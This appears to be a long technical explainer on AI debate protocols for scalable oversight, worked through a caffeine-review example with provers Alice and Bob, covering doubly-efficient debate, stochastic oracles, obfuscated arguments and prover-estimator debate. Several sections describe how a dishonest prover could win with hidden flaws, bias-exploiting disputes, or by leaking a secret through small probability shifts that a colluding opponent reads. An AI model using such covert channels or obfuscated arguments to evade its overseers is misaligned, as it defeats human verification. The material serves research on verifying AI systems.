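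The designer can also measure how good Bob is by inserting false marks into past reviews where people have already read every study, then counting how often Bob finds them. The measured rate is probably too favourable, because Bob may find planted errors but miss the ones a capable Alice would choose.

### Two provers and a single reading

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows most clearly how much an honest opponent helps. Its verifier has to pick the more accurate of two AI models when checking the truth is expensive. Suppose two programs each predict which studies methodologists would call flawed. Without help, the verifier would need methodologists' verdicts on about 1/0.05² = 400 studies to compare the programs' error rates to within 0.05.

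If there are two provers and one of them is honest, the verifier needs at most one verdict from the methodologists. The verifier draws the 400 studies and asks both provers what methodologists say about each. If the provers agree on every study, their answers are right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree on any, the verifier picks one disputed study, has methodologists read it, and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.

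Random sampling fails when the programs differ on only a few studies in a million, because a sample will probably contain none of them. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers count the disagreements by repeated halving, just as Alice and Bob counted primes, which leaves a single study to check after about twenty rounds. The verifier can use the same method to ask for, say, the 58th disagreement and confirm that exactly 57 come before it. By choosing positions at random, it samples the disagreements without searching for them. It ends up with a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε it chooses. (Here ε measures precision, not robustness.) With only one prover, the verifier would need to know the truth about almost every study. The method treats the models as black boxes and uses no algebra, but the provers may need exponential time.

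All of this assumes that the honest prover is always right. If both provers merely predict methodologists well, each may be wrong about a few of the 400, and the one disputed reading could discredit the better prover. The accuracy of that reading matters just as much, because a verifier that relies on one reader who is wrong 30 per cent of the time will trust the liar equally often. The verifier should use its budget on that single disputed question, where 31 fresh readers bring the error below 1 per cent.

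Canetti and colleagues partly answer the worry about honesty. They expect such protocols to still work when both provers are self-interested, as long as their interests conflict, and they cite a related protocol, already in commercial use, in which competing parties earn more by telling the truth. Two copies of one AI model do not automatically have conflicting interests, so the designer has to create the conflict through training.

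### A decision rule

The designer can go through the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Can a program carry out every step? One prover is enough, and the algebraic methods hold even if that prover is dishonest.
2. Have trusted people already given and signed all the answers? Use one prover and check the signatures.
3. Can the verifier afford *k* ln(1/δ)/ε readings, where *k* is the number of readers per question and ε is a share of false answers that the conclusion is known to survive? Use one prover and random checks, and make sure that she fixes her answers before the verifier chooses its sample. A budget of 50 readings with one reader per question and a 1 per cent error requires ε to be at least 0.09.
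4. Is there an opponent who wants to win and reliably finds planted errors? Use debate, with some random checks in case he misses something. Add cross-examination, with copies that share no memory, if the claim concerns an object too large to write out.

If every answer is "no", the verifier should have people read everything or decline to certify the conclusion.

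## Settling one disputed step with two provers

A verifier that uses its whole budget on one disputed study needs to know that the dispute decides the case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives one protocol for readers whose answers never vary and another for readers whose answers do. "Doubly efficient" means that the verifier and the honest prover both have a manageable amount of work. In the 2018 version of debate, an honest prover might have needed exponentially many steps to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

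### When the answers are fixed

If each question always gets the same answer, the protocol described for the caffeine review is enough. Alice writes out every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only these and checks the step with at most one question to a reader. Alice wins if the step follows from those entries.

Bob has to name the step where Alice introduced the error. Suppose only 49 studies count, but Alice falsely marks study 12 as the fiftieth. Her total of 50 and her conclusion that a majority supports the claim are both false, but they follow correctly from her marks, so Bob would lose if he named either. He has to name the mark on study 12, which does not follow from the study's text.

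A transcript with a false conclusion always contains a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, because a transcript in which every step follows is the true transcript. If Alice is honest, there is no such step, so Bob loses whichever step he names.

For a plan with *T* steps, each honest prover does work on the order of *T* log *T*, and the number of questions to readers does not grow with *T*. This requires that the verifier be allowed to skip most of the transcript. If it has to read everything the provers write, Alice can instead describe the state of the computation at its halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until one step remains. The verifier still asks a reader at most one question, but it has to read a full snapshot of the computation's memory in every round.

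The protocol also works if the researcher supplies no plan and only asks whether caffeine helps. Alice then proposes a plan and justifies it, and the transcript begins with a step-by-step check of her justification. Bob can dispute those steps like any others.

### When the answers vary

With a stochastic oracle there is no single true transcript, because two runs of the same plan can keep different studies. Alice and Bob therefore build one run together. At each step:

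1. Alice states a probability *p̂* that the result is 1, given the entries it depends on.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, *z*.
4. The result of the step is 1 if *z* ≤ *p̂*, and 0 otherwise.
5. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it and disputes *p̂*.

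If Bob never aborts, the result of the last step is the verdict. If he aborts, the verifier puts the disputed question to *r* readers and compares the share of yeses with *p̂*. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4*d*) or more, and otherwise she wins the whole debate. The published settings are

*d* = ⌈150*K*⌉ and *r* = 192*d*² ln 100

where *K* measures how strongly the conclusion responds to changes in the readers' answers.

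The joint coin flip in steps 2 and 3 stops either prover from choosing the results. If Alice drew the random number alone, she could honestly state 75 per cent for every study and still report whichever outcome suited her. Adding a number from each prover prevents this, because *z* is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other. Because the copies are isolated, neither prover can pick a number based on the other's.

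### One dispute over study 12

Suppose the debate reaches whether study 12 contains a clear flaw, and Alice says ¾ of readers would see one. The two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, so *z* is 0.43. This is below 0.75, so study 12 counts as flawed in this run and drops out of the review. If *z* had been 0.9, the study would have stayed in.

Bob has made his own estimate of the readers' share. An honest Bob aborts if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2*d*). Suppose he estimates 60 per cent, which is far enough from Alice's figure that he aborts.

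With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million. Alice wins if between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent of those readers see a flaw, for example if 14.9 million do. She loses if Bob's figure of 60 per cent is right. The outcome of the coin flip does not affect the dispute.

At two hours each, these readings take about 40 million hours, roughly 200,000 times as long as having one person read each of the 99 studies. The number of questions in the theorem is constant in the sense that it does not depend on the length of the plan. With these settings, the protocol saves readings only if the full check would need more than 20 million judgements.

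No field has 20 million methodologists. If the relevant population has 5,000 members and each has a settled view of study 12, the verifier can learn the exact share by asking all of them. This caps the number of readings at 5,000, which is still about 50 times as many as the full check needs.

### How strongly a conclusion responds

*K* comes from the Lipschitz condition. Let *M* be the plan, *O* the real readers and *O*′ any other oracle. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if

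|P(*M* accepts with *O*) − P(*M* accepts with *O*′)| < *K* × (largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any question)

for every input. The difference between the oracles on a question is the difference between their probabilities of a yes. All the probabilities can shift at once, so many tiny changes may add up to a large one.

When a conclusion requires a yes on every one of *m* studies and the plan asks one reader about each, the plan accepts with probability *pᵐ*, where *p* is the probability that a reader says yes. With 99 studies and *p* = 0.988, this is 30 per cent, below the one-third limit for a false claim. With *p* = 0.996, it is 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds limit for a true one. A shift in *p* of less than one percentage point therefore changes the correct verdict from reject to accept. *K* can be as high as *m*, which it reaches when readers are unanimous.

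A clear majority is much more stable. Suppose the plan needs at least 50 yeses out of 99 and each reader says yes with probability 0.7. Small shifts in that probability hardly affect the outcome, and it has to fall by about 0.2 to reverse the result. The largest ratio of change in the outcome to change in the probabilities, *K*, is about 3.4. With more studies, *K* approaches 1/0.2 = 5 but never exceeds it. In general, if the share of readers who say yes is above one half by a margin μ, *K* stays near or below 1/μ, however many studies there are.

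A close majority lies between these cases. If readers split evenly, *K* is about 0.8√*m*. The number of readings per dispute grows with *K*², so here it grows in proportion to *m*, as fast as the full check does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore claim savings only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the plan's length.

The table uses the published formulas.

| Conclusion | *K* | Tolerance, 1/(4*d*) | Readings per dispute |
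|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's answer decides | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Majority of 99, yes with probability 0.7 | 3.4 | 1/2,040 | 230 million |
| Majority of 99, yes with probability 0.53 | 7.6 | 1/4,560 | 1.1 billion |
| All 99, yes with probability 0.996 | 82 | 1/49,200 | 130 billion |
| All 99, majority of nine readers on each | 4.4 | 1/2,640 | 390 million |

The last row shows that a designer can reduce *K* by changing the plan. If the plan takes the majority answer of nine fresh readers on each study, small changes in *p* have almost no effect on the conclusion. The full check becomes nine times as long, but a dispute needs about 350 times fewer readings. Since nobody carries out the full check, the extra length adds only machine time.

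Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by comparing the even-or-odd question with the average of a survey, which a few wrong answers barely change. They argue that the even-or-odd question is almost meaningless when the answers can contain small errors. The argument is less convincing for a rule that every study must be sound. People do use such rules, for instance when they certify each component of an aircraft.

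### Where the proof needs fresh answers

The proof treats Alice's stated probabilities as a second oracle. If each stated probability is within 1/*d* of the readers' true share, the run that she and Bob build is a run of the plan with a slightly different oracle. Its chance of accepting then differs from the chance under the real oracle by at most *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. The rest of the proof shows that Alice will probably lose if she strays further.

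If the claim is true, an honest Alice estimates each share from a large number of predicted answers. The chance that any of her estimates is off by 1/(8*d*) or more is at most 1/50 over the whole debate. If Bob disputes a good estimate, the readers confirm it with probability at least 49/50. She therefore wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634

which is above the promised 3/5.

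If the claim is false, the outcome depends on how far Alice's figure is from the truth:

- If it is off by 3/(4*d*) or more, an honest Bob almost certainly aborts and the readers almost certainly confirm that she is wrong.
- If it is off by less than 3/(8*d*), Bob almost never aborts, but the figure is close enough for the Lipschitz condition to limit its effect.
- Between those values Bob may or may not abort. If he does, he wins with probability at least 49/50, and if he doesn't, the Lipschitz condition again limits the effect.

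Adding the plan's own chance of accepting to the possible errors gives

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5

This argument uses fresh randomness in four places:

1. Every answer in the full check is a new draw. If the plan asks about study 12 twice and the answer persists, the second answer is certain once the first is known, and Alice's 75 per cent is wrong for it.
2. Each prover estimates the readers' share from independent predicted answers. A model that can state the share directly doesn't need these samples.
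3. At least one number in each coin flip is random and independent of everything that came before.
4. The verifier's *r* readers answer independently once the question is fixed.

Only the fourth use involves real people during the debate, and it works only if their answers are almost uncorrelated. Suppose two readers' answers to the question about study 12 have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all the readers have just read the same news story about fraud. Twenty million readers would then be no more informative than 100 independent ones. A true share of 75 per cent would typically come out about four percentage points too high or too low. That error is 26 times the tolerance, so an honest Alice would lose most disputes.

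The proof guarantees only that its verdict matches the one the full check would give, so it does not need independent evidence or readers whose errors are independent given the truth.

### The machine-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the stochastic theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right result with the stated probabilities. It also counts oracle queries, but does not cover memory use or other computing time.

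The Lean version also changes the Lipschitz condition. The paper fixes the real oracle and requires the condition to hold for every input, so one closely balanced review among thousands would require a high *K* for all of them. The Lean version also fixes the input, so *K* can reflect the margin of the review under debate.

The code in Irving's *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), posted for other Lean users, shows two further differences. The protocol itself flips the coin, so nobody has to trust a random number from either prover. Each player also receives the entire history of the debate at every step, so a question that comes up twice counts as two different questions. A dishonest Alice can therefore give different figures for the same question after different series of coin flips, which no single oracle could do. Holland and colleagues deal with this by stating the Lipschitz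 condition for probabilities that may depend on the history.

The numerical constants in the printed and formalised proofs differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formalised ones. One exponent in the printed completeness argument is four times too large, but the bound it supports is still correct.

Both sets of constants can be improved. The printed proof uses a weak form of the bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with a sixth of the readings, or 3.3 million for *K* = 1. The factor of 150 in *d* is also larger than necessary. With *d* = 20*K* and Hoeffding's inequality, the same proof gives completeness 0.59 and soundness 0.44, and a dispute takes about 59,000 readings when *K* = 1.

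Because the gap between completeness and soundness is narrower, the verifier has to repeat the protocol more often. With a threshold halfway between the two, it needs about 416 runs instead of 231 to bring both errors down to 1 per cent. The better constants still reduce the total from 4.6 billion readings to about 25 million if Bob aborts in every run, but that is too many to be practical for 99 studies.

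### When the verifier's readers share a bias

The tolerance is so small that even a slight shared bias can decide a dispute. Suppose 75 per cent of methodologists would call study 12 flawed, but 77 per cent of the people who sign up as readers call it flawed. This bias of two percentage points is twelve times the tolerance for *K* = 1.

If the provers predict the profession's answers rather than the volunteers', the bias hurts whichever prover is honest, just as relying on a single strict reader would. An honest Alice who says 75 per cent loses if a dishonest Bob disputes just one such question. If she is dishonest and says 77 per cent, the readers confirm her figure when an honest Bob disputes it, and she wins the whole debate, whatever else is wrong with her transcript.

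Completeness therefore falls to nearly 0, and the chance of accepting a false claim rises to nearly 1. More readings only make these results more certain, because they measure the wrong share more precisely.

The damage is smaller if both provers have learned to predict the volunteers, as they probably would if the same volunteers judged the training debates. Neither prover then has an advantage, and the protocol correctly reports the result the full check would give with volunteers as its readers. The Lipschitz condition limits how far this result can be from the one the profession would give. A bias of at most two points on every question changes the plan's chance of accepting by less than 2*K* points. For the clear majority, with *K* = 3.4, this is under 7 points. For the close majority it is about 15 points, which could raise a false claim's chance of acceptance from 30 to 45 per cent,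 a level at which the protocol guarantees nothing. With *K* = 82, the limit is more than 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

A designer should therefore train the provers on the same population the verifier draws its readers from. If the verifier later recruits different readers, it must let the provers learn about them before relying on any verdict.

### Counting bits instead of readings

The figure of 20 million readings can't be compared directly with the few bits that a verifier needs in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because the two results count different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to read, from the input and the debate's transcript together, to decide correctly. They assume that the provers have unlimited computing power and that the input bits are fixed and correct.

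One of their bounds comes from a circuit, a network of logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the name of the gate, then Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates this takes at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. If a circuit of 512 gates works out whether at least 50 of the 99 studies count, the verifier needs at most 12 bits. A circuit with a million gates needs about 23.

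The value of each bit a verifier reads can determine which of two bits it reads next, so the answer of a verifier that reads *q* bits can depend on at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> different bits. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the verifier must read at least log₂ *n* bits. For the caffeine review, this lower bound is 7 bits, so the bound of 12 is close to the best possible.

The main theorem is that a verifier reading on the order of log *n* bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. To show that PSPACE/poly problems need so few bits, the proof starts with an ordinary debate whose verifier would read a long transcript. Alice simulates that verifier and writes down every step of its computation,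 Bob names one faulty step, and the new verifier checks only that step. Letting the verifier make random choices does not reduce the number of bits in the main cases.

Proving that some problem needs slightly more bits would be a major result in circuit complexity. If a problem in NP needed at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates. The best known lower bound for such problems is about 5*n*.

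The theorem counts the seven bits that name study 12 and the one bit that records its verdict equally, although only the verdict takes a methodologist's time. Reaching that verdict may take 31 fresh readings if readers are right 70 per cent of the time, and thousands or millions if the dispute concerns a probability. The designer has to plan for those readings separately.

### What a winning prover can still convey

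The tolerance leaves Alice some freedom even when she wins honestly, because she can move every probability slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues ask how she could use it. In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

To measure this, they give Alice a secret *Q*, which is either +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the verdict. At each step she honestly estimates the readers' share, then adds Δ*Q* to her estimate. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the plan's chance of accepting. For *K* = 1, this allows a shift of up to 1/2,400. Larger shifts are riskier for her, and an honest Bob begins to catch them as they approach 1/(2*d*).

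The shifts change the odds of the coin flips, so the results of the steps carry information about *Q*. The amount of information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the transcript reveals *Q* completely. With half the shift, Alice needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

With a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. In a review with 99 judgements on which readers split 75 to 25, the results would convey less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. This leak is a concern for very long computations, but not for the caffeine review.

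A dispute can reveal far more, because the verifier then sees the figure itself. If Alice estimates a share from *R* predicted answers, her honest figure is a multiple of 1/*R*. Unless 2*R*Δ is a whole number, the values she can reach by adding Δ do not overlap with those she can reach by subtracting it, so anyone who knows *R* and Δ can read *Q* from a single disputed figure. An honest Bob would rarely dispute such a small shift, but a Bob colluding with Alice could do so deliberately. Holland and colleagues suggest changing the precision of the reports, which would need its own analysis. Rounding to three decimal places, for example, would hide most of the signal.

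Alice may also reveal something without shifting anything. Holland and colleagues describe a search for one marked entry in a long list, where three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. An unbiased search always returns a marked entry, and three times out of four that entry is from the fuller half. In the caffeine review, a prover who must show one flawed study may similarly reveal which laboratory produces most of the flawed studies.

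As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob make a second kind of challenge, claiming that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps, even if each figure is within the tolerance. The verifier then estimates the readers' share at all *W* steps and adds up the differences from Alice's figures. An honest Alice still wins true claims with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who shifts every figure by at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins with probability at most 1/150.

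To catch a shift of 1/(16*d*), the window must cover at least 256 steps, which is more than the number of judgements in the caffeine review. If each of those steps is a judgement and *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 11 billion readings for one challenge. The check also works only if the shifts have the same sign. Alice could raise her figures on odd steps and lower them on even ones when *Q* is +1, and do the reverse when *Q* is −1. The differences would cancel over the window, but someone who knew the pattern would learn just as much.

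## Combining many pieces of evidence

Both protocols for settling a disputed step require Alice to write out the whole review in steps that a reader could judge. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this, because the full version may be too long even for a machine to write. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims, Bob picks one that he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one, until they reach a sub-claim small enough for a reader to judge. This works only if Bob can tell which sub-claim is false.

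### A flaw that neither side can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument with a fatal error that the opponent cannot locate. For example, Alice claims that the product of two secret primes is itself prime, and Bob knows she is wrong but cannot find the false step. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they ran into this when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater seemed able to build such an argument for every problem they studied.

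Their method works for almost any false conclusion *F*. Alice picks a related statement *A* that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Suppose *F* is "caffeine improves exam results" and *A* is "caffeine does not disturb students' sleep". If *F* is false, exactly one of her assertions is false, the first if caffeine disturbs sleep and the second if it doesn't. She then splits each assertion again. If she chooses the new statements carefully, a true assertion splits into two true ones, and a false assertion into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, and Bob can do no better than pick one at random.

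An honest argument can look much the same to a judge as a dishonest one, because in both cases one debater trusts a long chain of reasoning and the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. In one of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped, around 30 questions covered less than half of the reasoning. On the final questions, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of an answer to favour the honest debater.

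Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between provers with limited computing power can establish much less than PSPACE. They put the limit at MA, the class of problems whose complete written proof a computer can check in polynomial time using random choices.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one possible defence, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. He could multiply two primes he has chosen, so that he already knows the answer, and ask her which interval contains a factor. If she can't find it, he should not trust her assertions about the first number. This test works for some kinds of argument but not others.

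### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. The corrected protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
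2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into *q* sub-claims, which an agreed rule combines into an answer.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over all possible combinations of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A random draw from this distribution, combined by the rule, gives a new answer to the current claim, counted as 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low", she gains the new answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse. Either amount can be negative.
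5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the next one in question. The debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom, a reader's answer takes the place of the random draw.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, where the designer sets ρ. Before the reader answers, an isolated copy of Alice supplies the evidence the reader needs, so Alice can't adapt it to the course of the debate.

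The rewards depend on the size of the error because a simple win or loss would encourage overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a statement that is 98 per cent likely to be true. If the debater closer to the outcome won, then 98 times out of 100 a debater who said 99.99 per cent would beat one who said 98 per cent. Bob needs a joint distribution because he may know that one of two sub-claims is false without knowing which, and giving each a probability of 50 per cent would not express that.

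### One round on the caffeine review

Suppose caffeine improves learning, and Alice says so. She splits the claim into three sub-claims: that caffeine improves results in chemistry, in history and in statistics. The rule is that at least two must be true. All three are, and a reader can check each one directly. The designer has set ρ to 2, so the weights are ¼ for the initial reward, ½ for the first round and 1 for the reader's answer.

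If Bob is honest, he says 100 per cent throughout, and Alice earns ¼. If he lies and says 40 per cent, her expected initial reward falls to 0.1. She replies that his figure is too low, and he has two main options:

- He can tell the truth about the sub-claims. The draw then gives a yes, which is 0.6 above his earlier figure. At a weight of ½, Alice gains 0.3, for a total of 0.4.
- He can keep lying, by claiming that there is a 60 per cent chance that two of the three sub-claims, he can't say which, are false. This fits his earlier figure, so Alice gains nothing in this round. But it gives each sub-claim a probability of only 60 per cent. When she picks chemistry and the reader says yes, she gains 0.4, for a total of 0.5.

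Bob does worse than if he had been honest in both cases.

Now suppose that caffeine doesn't help, but Alice argues that it does, using an obfuscated argument with five sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives her main claim a probability of zero, so she gets no initial reward. He then says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his zero for the main claim and gives each sub-claim a probability of 80 per cent. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero, so Bob can defeat the argument without finding the false sub-claim.

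If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.8. The proof therefore assumes that Bob can draw on the same knowledge as Alice. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers. In the discussion, Irving said he expected the assumption to hold if the provers are similar and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a very different or stronger model.

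### Arguments that depend on too much

Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all five sub-claims are true, but he still gives the main claim zero and says that one of the five is false. Alice loses her initial ¼ and gains only 0.2 when the reader confirms the sub-claim she picked, so Bob benefits from lying. With 99 sub-claims that must all be true, she would gain only 0.01.

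To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be stable. Let *z* be the true answers to the sub-claims and *z*′ a random set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the rule gives a different result for *z*′ than for *z*) ≤ ρε

ρ is 1.5 when two of three true sub-claims must hold, and 5 when all of five must hold. The designer could allow the five-part argument by setting ρ to 5, but the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim. With *d* = 3, raising ρ from 2 to 5 cuts that reward from 1/16 to 1/625, which gives training a much weaker signal.

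Any step-by-step computation can be split in half repeatedly, and both halves must be correct each time. This gives *q* = 2 and ρ = 2. Errors then grow as fast as the number of steps, and the debate saves no work over checking every step. Debate saves work only when ρ is well below *q*.

The 2025 version instead defined stability using the probability that each sub-claim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. An argument was (ε, ρ)-stable if changing all these conditional probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of accepting the conclusion by less than ρε. This definition led to an error in the main theorem, which later co-authors Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed.

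The definitions differ because Bob can make his errors coincide. If his probabilities for the three true sub-claims about chemistry, history and statistics are each wrong by 10 per cent, and the errors are independent, the conclusion flips 2.8 per cent of the time. But he can instead claim a 15 per cent chance that two of them, picked at random, are false together. Each probability is still wrong by only 10 per cent, yet the conclusion now flips 15 per cent of the time. The debate then tests only one sub-claim, so Bob's penalty reflects only that 10 per cent error.

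### The two theorems

The main theorem compares the rewards for honest and dishonest play. Let *n* be the length of the question.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that her argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. She then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.
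- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. His strategy is a circuit whose size is on the order of *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η², and each gate may consult Alice.

Soundness does not require her argument to be stable or her sub-claims to be answerable.

The second theorem describes what training should lead to. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to the best strategy available, knowing that a follower will respond as well as possible. Here Alice leads, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. Suppose she can answer the sub-claims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, and her argument is stable on all but the same fraction. Then, in every sufficiently exact equilibrium, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore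 recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, and point out that a developer can tell from her average reward whether training has worked.

These guarantees hold only on average over a set of questions, so a particular false review may still pass. A later protocol by Li and colleagues removes this limitation for the same class of problems.

The proof builds Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth with an advantage of at least δ, he adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. After at most 9 × 2^*q*/δ² corrections, no such test remains. With three sub-claims (*q* = 3) and δ = 0.1, that is at most 7,200 corrections. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because finding each correction requires knowing the true answers.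 The proof therefore establishes that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't establish that training will find him.

Even this Bob needs a very large circuit. If the designer wants Alice to be right 90 per cent of the time, with three sub-claims per round, *d* = 3 and ρ = 2, the formula gives a circuit size of about nine billion times *n*, not counting an unknown constant. Splitting the caffeine review into 99 sub-claims at once would make the factor *q*2^(3*q*) alone larger than 10⁹¹, so the theorem is useful only when Alice can split each claim into a few parts.

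### Voting over independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving expected independent evidence to provide stability. They adapted John von Neumann's method for correcting errors, which repeats each step several times and takes a majority vote.

Their condition, *s*-supportedness, requires every basic claim that a reader would judge to have *s* separate pieces of evidence. Each piece must be very likely to lead to the right answer, whatever answers the other pieces lead to. The proof requires the chance of a wrong answer to be below ε/(4*n*), which is 2.5 in a million for ε = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, readers who are each right about a piece of evidence 70 per cent of the time would need 162 independent votes on it to reach that level.

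Suppose the sub-claim that study 12 counts depends on ten conditions, such as random assignment and examiners not knowing who had taken caffeine. If Bob's probability for each condition is wrong by 1 per cent and the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time.

Now let a majority of κ pieces of evidence decide each condition. For *w* conditions, the proof uses

κ = 3 ln(2*w*/ε) / ln(1/(6ε(1 − 3ε/2)))

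With *w* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 8.1, so nine pieces are enough, and an odd number prevents tied votes. The proof allows each piece an error of up to 1.5 per cent, which covers both Bob's misstatement and the evidence's own errors. The chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong must then stay below 0.5 per cent. Five pieces per condition already achieve this, because a majority of five is wrong 0.0033 per cent of the time, which adds up to at most 0.033 per cent across all ten conditions. Under the 2025 definition, the argument is now (0.01, ½)-stable, so errors at least halve at each level instead of growing.

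The number of pieces of evidence multiplies with depth, since each vote at a higher level needs fresh evidence at every level below it. With κ votes at each of *d* levels, every basic claim needs *s* = κ^*d* independent pieces. Five votes at each of three levels require 125 pieces, and nine votes require 729. All of this evidence has to exist, even though the reader examines very little of it.

The vote also increases the number of sub-claims per round to *w*κ, or 50 in this example. According to UK AISI, the 2025 proof has an overhead factor of 2^*q*, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 sub-claims. The general construction needs far more sub-claims, because *w* is on the order of (8/ε)^*c* for a computation of *n*^*c* steps. For ε = 0.01 and *c* = 2, that is about 640,000 conditions per round, although this number does not grow with *n*.

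### A false claim with five supporting documents

Without voting, an unstable argument affects only completeness. The protocol may reject a correct review, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. With voting, soundness also depends on the evidence being independent, because the debate now decides whether most of the evidence supports each condition. If the errors in the evidence are correlated, most of it can support a condition that is false.

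Suppose the examiners in study 12 knew who had taken caffeine. Alice claims that they didn't and offers five pieces of evidence: the methods section, the trial's registration, the ethics form, a note in the data file and a co-author's email. All five repeat a mistaken statement by the lead author. Bob has to estimate the probability that readers will say each document supports Alice's claim. Each one clearly does, so an honest Bob gives high probabilities, the readers say yes each time, and Alice's false claim passes by five votes to none.

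Bob may know that all five documents go back to the same person, but he can't use this in the protocol. If he lowers his probabilities, Alice says "too low", a reader confirms the document, and Bob loses. A joint distribution doesn't help him either, because it describes the readers' answers, which are all yes.

If the five documents had separate sources, each wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. If all five share a single source, the majority is wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, about 450 times as often. If each of the ten conditions has its own single source, and all ten should fail, at least one is wrongly confirmed 14 per cent of the time. The risk is higher if Alice chooses which sources the readers see.

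The designer could require Alice to add a sub-claim that the five documents have separate sources, and let Bob dispute it. But the vote would then depend on that one sub-claim. An error of 1 per cent in its probability could change the conclusion by 1 per cent, twice what (0.01, ½)-stability allows. Alice would need several independent pieces of evidence that the first five are independent to protect the sub-claim with another vote.

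### Voting after the correction

The July 2026 version no longer includes the result about voting. A calculation shows why the old construction does not work under the corrected definition. The table gives the largest chance of a wrong conclusion when the probability of each answer is off by 1 per cent. It assumes that all the evidence about the ten conditions is correct and that 66 of the 99 studies count.

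| Rule | Independent errors | Errors that Bob can make coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All ten conditions must hold | 9.6% | 10% |
| All ten must hold, each decided by five votes | 0.01% | 16.7% |
| At least 50 of 99 studies must count | Almost 0 | 3.9% |

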